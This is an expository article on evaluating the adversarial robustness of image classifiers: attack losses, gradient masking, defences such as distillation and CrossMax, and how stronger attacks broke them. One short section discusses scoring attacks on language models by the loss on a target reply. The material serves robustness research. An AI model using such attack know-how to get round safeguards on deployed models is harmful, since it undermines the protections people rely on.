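Dividing the loss on attacked inputs by 0.693 gives an upper limit only on the share of inputs that this particular attack broke, which the tester could have counted directly. A stronger attack may break many more. Robey and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples. At the end of training, it classified 94.2% of test images correctly under FGSM but none under APGD, a stronger version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack. The tester would need a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss, such as one calculated from a Lipschitz constant, to limit the share of inputs that any permitted attack could break.

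### A recipe in which loss tracks accuracy

The best evidence in favour of using the loss comes from the 238 training runs of Bartoldson and colleagues. They trained classifiers adversarially on artificial CIFAR-10 images produced by generative models, and varied the size of the network, the number of images and the images' quality. The networks in the main runs had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, but all shared one architecture, one training method and one test, a 40-step PGD attack. For networks trained on one set of images, accuracy under this attack was close to a straight line:

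accuracy under attack = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). A loss lower by 0.1 corresponded to accuracy 7.5 percentage points higher.

The loss in this formula comes from TRADES, a training method that adds the clean cross-entropy to a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities on the original image and on the attacked one. Bartoldson and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of five. Their test attack also targeted a margin instead of cross-entropy. So the close fit shows that a training objective can track robust accuracy very well, but it isn't direct evidence about the cross-entropy measured under an ordinary PGD attack.

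The regression also used only each network's lowest-loss checkpoint, which leaves out checkpoints from later in training, when robust overfitting can set in. The line can't hold at losses below 0.34, where it would predict more than 100% accuracy. A different recipe could easily have a different line. For example, rescaling a network's logits would change its loss but not its accuracy. Within one recipe, the factors that determine a network's confidence tend to stay about the same, so differences in loss mostly reflect how well the network withstands the attack.

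Under those conditions, the loss was good enough to design networks by. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted it with

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B and E are constants for a given image quality. The exponents are small, so progress is slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters. They then chose network and dataset sizes that the fitted laws predicted would give a low loss for the available computing power. One of these networks, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.6% accuracy against AutoAttack. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters, used the same amount of training compute and was about a point worse. With more compute, they reached 73.7%.

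The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. Its estimated value for training images of perfect quality is 0.48, which the straight line converts to an accuracy of 89.8%, hence the forecast that robust accuracy on this benchmark will level off near 90%. This forecast extrapolates far with both formulas, since an accuracy of 73.7% corresponds to a loss of about 0.7 on the same line. A second version of the scaling law puts E at 0.52, which would mean a ceiling of 87%. Even getting close to the ceiling would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

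They compared the forecast with human accuracy. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set is 90.46%. This almost exactly matches the forecast ceiling, but probably partly by luck, because the three human raters all worked on the project and the two versions of the law gave different results. The attack had also searched for images that would fool the network rather than people.

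Still, the study gives a reason to expect some ceiling below 100%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. Removing the invalid images from the test would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. A lower attack loss isn't desirable on such images. If an attack has turned a picture of a horse into one that people see as a cat, a network that still assigns 99% probability to "horse" has a very low loss but is arguably wrong.

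### When the highest loss is not an error

Cross-entropy can be written in terms of the gaps between the correct class's logit and all the others:

L(x, y) = ln( 1 + Σ exp(z(k) − z(y)) )

where the sum runs over the wrong classes k. Every wrong class adds to the loss, but only the one with the highest logit can change the answer. An attack can therefore raise the loss a great deal by lifting many rivals a little, without getting any of them past the correct class.

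That is why, in the ten-class example from Robey and colleagues, the attack selects a correctly classified version of the picture with a loss of 2.21 nats over a misclassified one with a loss of 0.71. This can't happen with two classes, because there is only one wrong class, so the loss rises exactly when the margin falls. With more classes, two inputs can have the same loss but margins that differ by as much as ln(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. This limit is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

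As a remedy, Robey and colleagues propose an attack called BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. For each wrong class, it searches for the permitted change that raises that class's logit furthest above the correct one's. It then keeps the change that produced the largest gap. A positive gap means that the model misclassifies the image. If the largest possible gap isn't positive, no permitted change can fool the model. Maximising cross-entropy can't establish this, even with a perfect search. In practice, a search by gradient steps may not reach the largest gap, so BETA can also miss errors. It also needs one search per wrong class, which means nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet.

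The table gives the accuracy of three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under an 8/255 limit, each taken from the best point in its training. MART is another published variant of adversarial training.

| Training method | Cross-entropy attack, 10 steps | Cross-entropy attack, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.7% | 45.9% | 43.6% |
| TRADES | 47.9% | 47.8% | 44.3% |
| MART | 49.1% | 48.4% | 44.8% |

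BETA's nine searches total 90 steps per image, so it used more computation than either cross-entropy attack. But going from 10 steps to 40 lowered accuracy by less than a point, so more steps alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap. On networks like these, the mismatch between loss and error hides two to four points of vulnerability. It can hide much more on a network whose outputs are nearly flat, like the one Shafahi and colleagues trained with very strong label smoothing.

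Robey and colleagues also tested nine of the most robust public models. With 30 steps and a single start, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack, which ran for longer and restarted several times. One of AutoAttack's components, which also targets one wrong class at a time, did as well as BETA or slightly better with the same number of steps. The practical gain over good existing attacks was therefore small. The argument is mainly useful for explaining why attacks that target one wrong class at a time find errors that a plain cross-entropy attack misses.

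Cross-entropy is easier to justify for training a network than for attacking it. Divided by ln 2, it is never lower than the error count (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). Training lowers this upper limit, which eventually forces errors down, but an attacker can raise it without causing any errors. Robey and colleagues therefore kept cross-entropy for updating the weights and used BETA to generate the training examples. At its best point, the resulting network had 44.3% accuracy under APGD, against 44.4% for the network trained with PGD. Correcting the attacker's objective therefore did not raise peak robustness, although accuracy on ordinary images was higher, at 85.4% against 83.7%.

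### Does minimising the loss minimise the errors?

Even a perfect attack would leave a separate difficulty. If training makes a model's worst-case loss approach the lowest value any model could reach, its robust error rate should also approach the lowest possible rate. Theorists call a loss consistent if this holds for every data distribution. Without an attacker, cross-entropy and most other common losses are consistent.

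Theorists took some time to work out which losses are consistent under attack. According to Robey and colleagues, Bao and colleagues claimed in 2020 that no convex loss satisfies a related condition for linear models, and Awasthi and colleagues challenged the claim in 2021 and extended the analysis beyond linear models. (A loss is convex if its graph never bends downwards. Cross-entropy is convex as a function of the margin in two-class problems.) Meunier and colleagues then showed in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent under attack. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) found the exact condition under which a loss is consistent.

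In their version of the counterexample, two classes are equally common, and the examples of both are spread evenly over the same ball, so nothing distinguishes them. The attacker can move any point to any other point in the ball. No model can do better than giving the same answer everywhere, which is wrong half the time. A model that does this with a score of 0 has a worst-case loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the lowest possible.

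A model could instead have a score of +0.01 at the exact centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker puts every negative example at the centre and every positive one elsewhere, so the model gets all of them wrong. Its worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^0.01), or 0.698 nats, which is only about 0.005 above the best possible. Shrinking 0.01 towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to the optimum, but the robust error rate stays at 100% instead of 50%.

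The trouble starts with inputs that are equally likely to belong to either class. A score of 0 on such an input costs 0.693 nats. A score of +1 or −1 costs 0.81 on average, because the loss when the guess is wrong outweighs the saving when it is right. Cross-entropy therefore rewards a model for staying close to zero, where a tiny change of score flips the answer. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a loss φ is consistent under attack exactly when committing can be cheaper than sitting on the fence:

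½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0) for some score α

No convex loss can meet this condition, because the average of a convex function's values at α and −α is never lower than its value at 0.

The loss on attacked inputs can be a reliable measure of robustness for other losses, such as the ρ-margin loss. This loss is 1 for any wrong answer, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to a chosen value ρ, and stays at 0 from there. On an input whose two labels are equally likely, the average loss is 1 at a score of 0 but 0.5 at a score of ρ, so minimizing it moves the score away from 0. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that, for this loss, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess loss. However, the ρ-margin loss is flat for wrong answers, so its gradient there is zero and can't be used to correct them.

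How much this matters for cross-entropy depends on the data. Frank calls the ball example atypical. When the data are spread out smoothly, cross-entropy is consistent if the best robust classifier is essentially unique. An equivalent condition is that some optimal attack leaves almost no inputs on which both classes are equally likely. In the ball example, both classes are equally likely on every input.

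Frank also quantifies how far the error can lag behind the loss. For ordinary inputs, suppose that the more likely label always has a probability of at least q. The error rate can then exceed the lowest possible by at most

excess loss / ( ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) )

where the excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible. The table gives the result for an excess loss of 0.01 nats.

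| Probability of the more likely label (q) | Largest possible excess error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 2.7 points |
| 60% | 50 points |

Frank proves the same kind of proportional limit for attacked inputs, where the condition applies to the data after an optimal attack has moved them. A nearly optimal loss is therefore strong evidence of a nearly optimal error rate if the classes stay well apart under attack, but weak evidence if the attack makes many inputs ambiguous.

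All of these results concern two-class problems, allow the model to be almost any function, and use the exact worst-case loss. A trained network can represent only some functions, and its trainer measures only the loss on inputs found by an attack. The theorems show that minimising cross-entropy can fail, but not how often it does.

### The lowest loss that anyone could reach

An attack loss of 0.45 nats might mean that the model is poor, or that the threat model gives the attacker so much power that no model could do much better. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) show how to tell which is true for two-class problems in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*.

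Suppose an attacker can move a positive and a negative example to the same point. A model's probabilities for the two classes add up to 1 there, so the worst-case probabilities of the correct answers on the two examples can't add up to more than 1. Bhagoji and colleagues draw a graph in which each training example is a dot, and a line joins any two examples of opposite classes that the attacker can move to the same point. They then find the probabilities that give the lowest average loss while keeping the sum for each joined pair at or below 1. No model can have a lower worst-case loss on those examples.

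If one positive example conflicts with one negative example, the loss is lowest when the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.5, which makes the loss 0.69 nats. If the positive example conflicts with two negative examples, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1/3 for the positive example and 2/3 for each negative one, which makes the average loss 0.64 nats. An attacker can then make the model misclassify one example in three, and no model could prevent this.

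Bhagoji and colleagues calculated this floor for two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker could make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 5, or 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly.

| Model | Loss on training images |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.401 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 0.451 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-101 (larger) | 0.42 |
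| ResNet-18 with training labels based on the best possible probabilities | 0.419 |

The network's loss of 0.45 is close to the best that any model could achieve, though it would look poor in isolation because always answering "50%" gives 0.69. The model losses come from AutoAttack, so the true worst-case losses may be somewhat higher.

The networks were much further from the best possible error rate than from the best possible loss. The two gaps have different units, but the pattern fits the theory. When the lowest possible loss is as high as 0.4 nats, the attacker can create many ambiguous inputs, and a small excess loss can allow a large excess error. Bhagoji and colleagues add that the choice of loss can't be the only cause, because the networks also fell short of the best possible cross-entropy.

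At the usual limits for attacks on images, these floors don't explain a high loss. For two CIFAR-10 classes, the floor stayed at zero until the attacker could make changes of length about 4, and the 8/255 rule allows no change longer than 1.74. But the calculation covers only a finite sample of training images, and the floor rises as more images are added. A floor of zero therefore doesn't rule out the kind of ambiguous images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

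*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends such floors to any number of classes and to many other losses. With more than two classes, three or more examples may conflict at a single point, so there are many more combinations to check. Ignoring the larger groups reduces the computation and still gives a valid floor, though it may be lower than the true one.

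### Comparing losses under different limits

A recent experiment seems to show that the loss on attacked inputs is a poor measure of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) adversarially trained two small networks on all ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, one against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and the other against changes of up to 0.2. After 20 steps of PGD, their average losses were 0.388 and 0.440 nats. Durgule compares these losses with the networks' robust accuracies, 8% and 68%, and concludes that the average loss doesn't reliably distinguish robust models from fragile ones.

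But Durgule measured the losses under a threat model that limited the attacker to 0.1, and took the accuracies from a test with a limit of 0.2.

| Network trained against | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.1 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes up to 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Changes up to 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

At the limit where Durgule measured the losses, the networks' accuracies are almost as close as their losses. The study gives no average losses for the 0.2 limit, but the first network gets 91.6% of attacked images wrong there, so by the ln 2 bound its average loss on attacked images must be at least 0.916 × 0.693, or 0.64 nats. Its loss must therefore have risen sharply when the limit doubled, and anyone who measured it at the larger limit would probably have noticed the problem.

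In Durgule's matched figures, the network with the lower loss may have been slightly less robust, if the losses are listed in the same order as the accuracies. The loss figures cover only 3,000 images per network, all of which that network classified correctly before the attack. Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy suggests that about 85% of such images stayed correctly classified under attack for the network with a loss of 0.388, and about 89% for the one with a loss of 0.440. This is too little evidence for a conclusion, because the losses come from a single run of the attack on each image while the accuracies come from the worst of three, and the experiment is one author's work on one network design with two convolutional layers.

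The experiment shows how much the limit matters, since two networks that were nearly indistinguishable at a limit of 0.1 were 60 points apart at 0.2.

### Averages over a language model's reply

A tester can measure how close an attack on a language model is to success by choosing a target reply and calculating its average cross-entropy loss per token. This average can hide the one token that decides the outcome, because under greedy decoding the model always outputs the most probable token, and each choice affects everything that follows.

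If a model always picks the most likely next token, it can have a lower average loss on a target reply it never gives than on one it gives in full. Suppose the first token of a ten-token reply has a probability of 0.02, and each later token has a probability of 0.99 given the ones before it. The average loss is (3.91 + 9 × 0.01)/10 = 0.40 nats. Unless the remaining 0.98 is spread extremely thinly over other first tokens, one of them has a higher probability than 0.02, so the model starts differently and never gives this reply. If every token in another ten-token reply has a probability of 0.6, the average loss is higher, at 0.51 nats, but each token is the most likely one at its position, so the model produces the whole reply.

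The ranking changes if the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The chance of getting a reply word for word is then e raised to minus its total loss. The reply with the unlikely first token has a 1.8% chance and the other has 0.6%, so the reply with the lower loss is also more likely. So whether loss is the right measure of the threat depends partly on how the system chooses its tokens.

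If the *total* loss of a reply is below ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), every token in it has a probability above 0.5, so greedy decoding is certain to produce the reply. This is a demanding condition, since the average loss per token has to be below 0.069 nats for a ten-token reply and below 0.0069 nats for a hundred-token reply. Above those values, the average alone can't guarantee that the model will produce the reply.

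In practice, a low loss on a target reply does not reliably separate successful attacks on language models from failed ones. A model may begin with the target's words and then refuse. It may also comply in different words, and an attacker seldom needs one exact wording.

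## How can an attack report a low loss on a model that is still vulnerable?

A gradient attack reports a low loss on a vulnerable model when its search misses the inputs that the model misclassifies. In gradient masking, the gradient is exactly zero, changes at random between steps, or leads to a small bump in the loss right beside the image. The attack may then end on an input that the model still classifies correctly, even though the same threat model may allow inputs with a far higher loss.

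### When the gradient rounds to zero

The simplest cause is saturation, where the model gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label:

∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) − 1 if k is the correct class, and p(k) otherwise

To get the gradient with respect to the pixels, the attack multiplies each of these numbers by the gradient of its own logit and adds up the results:

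∇ₓ L = Σₖ ∂L/∂z(k) · ∇ₓ z(k)

The chicken picture, with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, shows how these numbers change as the logits grow.

| Logits multiplied by | Cat | Chicken | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | −0.31 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | −0.000006 | 0.000000006 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tiny numbers in the second row don't slow PGD down, because it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. A pixel with a gradient of a millionth moves as far as one with a gradient of 1. In the third row, the true probability of cat is about 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in single precision, a common number format for neural networks, is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero, and every pixel's gradient becomes zero too. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD moves no pixel, however many steps it takes.

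In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu calculated how far apart the two highest logits must be for this to happen. The gap is about 16.6 in half precision, 103.3 in single precision and 744.4 in double precision. Double precision would therefore restore the gradient in the third row, where the gap is 120, but multiplying the logits by 1,000 would remove it again.

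Suppose a two-class model has a margin of 200 on an image, and an attacker can shift the margin by up to 300. The worst image the attacker can make has a margin of −100 and a loss of 100 nats. PGD starts at a margin near 200, computes a gradient of zero and reports a loss of zero. A random starting point seldom helps, because random changes shift the margin much less than tailored ones. If the tester divides the logits by 100, the margin is 2 and the possible shift is 3. PGD then has a gradient to follow and can find the error. The same altered image fools the original model.

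Croce and Hein ran this test on a real CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change any of its decisions, and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The gradient vanished because the network's logit gaps are so large, up to about 25,000 in Yu and Xu's chart. Dividing a gap of that size by 1,000 leaves 25, which is small enough that the gradient no longer rounds to zero in single precision.

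Croce and Hein also attacked the network without rescaling it, using other objectives and methods. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.031, just under 8/255.

| Attack on the original network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 78.9% |
| PGD on the logit margin | 40.2% |
| Square, a random search without gradients | 48.0% |
| AutoAttack | 40.2% |

PGD with the cross-entropy loss made the network look almost twice as robust as it was. Croce and Hein tried three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and all six versions gave the same robust accuracy, 78.94%. The few images that PGD did break were presumably those on which the network's outputs were less extreme.

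Atzmon and colleagues themselves reported 43.2%, which is close to AutoAttack's figure and far below 79%. Their network was about as robust as the adversarially trained one of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 44.0% under AutoAttack at nearly the same limit. A model with badly masked gradients can therefore still have some real robustness.

### A loss that ignores scale

An attack can avoid saturation by leaving out the softmax. PGD on the logit margin does this, since the margin involves no exponentials. But the margin still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They propose a loss that rescaling can't affect, the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

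DLR(x, y) = −m(x, y) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here m is the logit margin, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the chicken picture, the loss is −1.2/(2.2 − 0.3) = −0.63. Multiplying all three logits by 100 also multiplies both differences by 100, so the loss is still −0.63. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the answer is right and is positive only when the answer is wrong.

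The division also affects where the attack searches. The ratio gets closest to zero when the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is well below them, which steers the attack towards a single rival class and a change of answer. (With only two classes there is no third logit, so the formula doesn't apply.)

The choice of loss mattered even more on another network, by Pang and colleagues, which classified 93.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.5% when APGD maximised cross-entropy, and to 0.0% when APGD maximised a version of DLR that targets one wrong class at a time. A tester who ran only the first attack would have ranked the network among the most robust in the world.

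Most networks show much smaller differences. Averaged over the models that Croce and Hein tested with a limit on how much each pixel could change, APGD left 54.0% accuracy with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with DLR. DLR is useful mainly because it fails less badly. With the best search settings for each loss, they found that the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

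Yu and Xu object that the margin and DLR losses both discard information. Cross-entropy depends on every logit, whereas the margin uses two and DLR at most three or four. When they limited how many logits could influence the attack, it got stronger as they allowed more, although the difference was only about a point on the network they tested. They instead keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits at every step to hold the gap between the top two at a value where rounding has little effect. In half precision, the relative error was smallest at a gap of about 1 and rose again as the gap approached zero, so shrinking the logits too far also increases the error.

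An attack may be stronger if it uses both kinds of loss in turn. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, started each attack with cross-entropy and then switched to DLR. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this left 67.7% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for cross-entropy alone and 68.2% for DLR alone. The attack that targets one wrong class at a time left 67.3% but took seven times as long. The order of the losses mattered, since starting with DLR and finishing with cross-entropy left 69.6%.

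Even a loss without a softmax, such as the margin between two logits, can have misleading gradients. If one logit responds to the pixels much more strongly than the other, its gradient dominates and may lead the attack away from a better direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies this as a separate cause of overestimated robustness. An ensemble of attacks designed to address it beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences.

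### Defensive distillation and obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, was the first major defence to fail because of saturation. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network at the same temperature, using the first network's softened probabilities as labels, and sets the temperature back to 1 when deploying it.

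If distillation used a temperature of 100 and the divided logits differed by 5 in training, the raw logits in the finished network differ by 500. That gap is well above the single-precision limit, so an attack that uses cross-entropy gets a gradient of zero. Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence with an attack, published in 2017, that used differences between logits instead. Distillation had stopped the existing attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

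Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that comes from a defence's design, and they distinguish three kinds (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018).

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the model isn't smooth. Xiao and colleagues built a network on this principle, called k-winners-take-all, in which each layer keeps its largest activations and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output jumps, and the gradient at one point gives no information about the output past the next jump. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein tested the network, FAB, an attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful change, didn't fool it on any image. Square, which needs no gradients, cut accuracy to 20.4%. With twice as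 many queries and ten restarts, Square cut accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they process an image. An attack step that works against one random draw may fail against the next. The standard countermeasure is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. They reported 40.8% robust accuracy, which Croce and Hein reduced to 18.2% using 20 draws per step. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

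Cross-entropy was the better objective for these randomised defences because maximising it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class, which leaves some room for random variation. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary may fail on the next random draw.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop that cleans it up before classification. The gradient is a product with one factor per step. Fifty factors of 0.1 give 10⁻⁵⁰, which single precision rounds to zero, and fifty factors of 10 give 10⁵⁰, which is too large for single precision to store.

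The entry rules for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, exclude much the same designs: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that such features often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness. These rules make a standard test more trustworthy, but they would also exclude a randomised defence that worked.

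A fully differentiable, deterministic model can also mask its gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes such models, built by putting a small convolutional network in front of a classifier, with a skip connection that carries the image past the network. The models were surprisingly resistant to PGD and to AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including FAB, which its designers had presented as effective against masked models. The study attributes the resistance to gradient masking and provides supporting evidence.

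### Logit pairing

Some methods mask gradients by adding a penalty to the training loss. Kannan and colleagues proposed several in 2018. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between a model's logits on an image and on an attacked version of it. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The last two need little computation because they don't run any attacks during training.

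Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Trost (2019), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the two computationally fast methods only made the attack's search harder and gave no robustness. Adversarial logit pairing may provide some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

The difference between the methods makes sense because adversarial logit pairing trains the model to respond the same way to an image and to an adversarial version of it, which is close to the definition of robustness. The methods that need less computation constrain the logits only on unaltered images, and a network can satisfy that constraint while its decision boundary stays close to those images. Label smoothing works in a similar way and has the same weakness.

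### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A defence from 2024 shows that masking can still get past a standard test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan called it "Ensemble everything everywhere" and reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at the 8/255 limit, without any adversarial training. It was also highly accurate on ordinary images and took little compute to run.

The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and feeds them all into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits. A rule named CrossMax combines these sets in three steps:

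1. For each layer, subtract the highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gave it.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the remaining scores.

The idea is that an attacker who fools one or two layers shouldn't be able to control the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found some evidence against gradient masking. When they started from a blank image and made unlimited changes to it so that the network would classify it as a cat, recognisable features of a cat appeared. Adversarially trained networks often behave this way, and the result suggested that an attack could follow the gradients successfully.

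Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and first checked whether the original tests were strong enough. They plotted the loss on a flat slice through the space around an image, with one direction leading to a known adversarial example. The surface was extremely spiky, with many small peaks and dips where a gradient search could get stuck. Much of the spikiness came from the defence's random choices, since fixing them made the surface much smoother. Averaging over many draws also smoothed it, but less.

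They then ran the original attack on a problem with known answers. They replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image had an adversarial version nearby. A sound attack should find nearly all of these versions, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time. Its failures on the real defence were therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Zhang and colleagues built a stronger attack from known parts. The table shows the accuracy that remained on each dataset as they added them.

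| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Also search on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also use more draws and steps, and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average while searching for adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues then tested these images on the full defence, and many fooled it too. CrossMax had therefore made existing adversarial inputs harder to find. This is probably because it takes each class's final score from a single layer, so a small change to the image can change which layer is used and make the previous gradient useless.

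These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset. Getting 11 of 100 correct gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 19% for the true accuracy, which is wide but still far below 62%. The tests also don't cover the larger, adversarially trained versions that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported to be more robust, because those models weren't public.

The first version of the re-evaluation had a serious bug, which Fort discovered. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's final image instead of from the original. After k stages, a pixel could have moved by k times the permitted 8/255, and some changes were ten times too large. The corrected version still breaks the defence and includes results from a separate team's evaluation.

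Unlike masking, a bug like this can make a model look less robust than it is. The code allowed changes outside the threat model, so it could report failures that no permitted attack would cause. For the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and wrote a separate program to test them against the original images and the original defence.

### Measuring how much a model masks

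Testers usually discover masking by building a stronger attack, which takes time and may fail. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for a cheaper method that would also show how badly a network masks its gradients. He began with three warning signs from Athalye and colleagues:

- an attack without access to gradients does better than one with access
- an attack with no limit on the size of its changes doesn't always succeed
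- raising the limit doesn't reduce accuracy

The second is a sign because an attacker who could change images without limit could turn them all into the same grey square, which no model could classify.

The table shows the third sign in two published CIFAR-10 defences. For comparison, it also includes a network that Carmon and colleagues trained adversarially with extra unlabelled images.

| Network | PGD, limit 8/255 | PGD, limit 16/255 | AutoAttack, limit 8/255 |
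|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 70.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scattering | 67.5% | 61.5% | 39.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.0% | 33.0% | 57.0% |

Doubling the limit lowered the comparison network's accuracy by 26 points, but lowered the other two networks' accuracy by only 3.5 and 6 points. Under PGD at the lower limit, the comparison network seemed the least robust of the three, but under AutoAttack it was 18 points ahead. The accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so small differences mean little.

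The other two signs were much less clear. With no limit, PGD left Adversarial Interpolation at 4.0%, which is suspicious, but Feature Scattering at 0.0%, which is normal. At the lower limit, an attack without access to gradients did at most half a point better than PGD on either network. A tester who relied only on these two signs could easily have passed Feature Scattering.

Gomes also followed the gradient away from images and plotted the loss along the way. In an undefended network the loss rose quickly and stayed high, while in a robust one it rose much less. In networks with masked gradients it rose sharply right beside the image and then fell again, so a single large step in that direction overshot the peak and failed as an attack.

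He turned these observations into measurements. One is the average size of the gradient, because a large gradient in a network that resists single-step attacks suggests a jagged loss. But saturation makes the gradient zero, so neither a large nor a small value can rule out masking. Another measurement compares the direction of the gradient at the image with the direction of PGD's final change. If the two differ a lot, the initial gradient was a poor guide. This works only if PGD finds a damaging change, and on both of the suspicious networks above, PGD missed many of the failures that AutoAttack found.

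The gap in robust accuracy between two attack objectives is a rough guide to masking. For six adversarially trained networks under the 8/255 limit, Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that robust accuracy was about 3 to 6 points higher with untargeted cross-entropy than with DLR aimed at one wrong class at a time. Some of this difference arises because the input with the highest loss isn't always misclassified. The gap was 39 points for Atzmon and colleagues' saturated network and 89 for Pang and colleagues'. A gap that large almost certainly means masking, but a small one may only mean that both attacks are failing for the same reason.

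Very large steps make PGD weaker on most networks. If they make it stronger, the gradient is probably not very informative, because PGD with such steps amounts to a random search with some guidance from the gradient. On Feature Scattering, Croce and Hein found that a cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy to 67.4% with steps of a tenth of the permitted change and to 57.3% with steps of twice the permitted change. AutoAttack lowered it to 36.6%, so even the larger steps missed many errors.

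### Harder to find or no longer there?

A masked model is harder to attack with an ordinary gradient method, but it doesn't necessarily have fewer adversarial inputs. The results above include many cases where a damaging change existed but PGD didn't find it.

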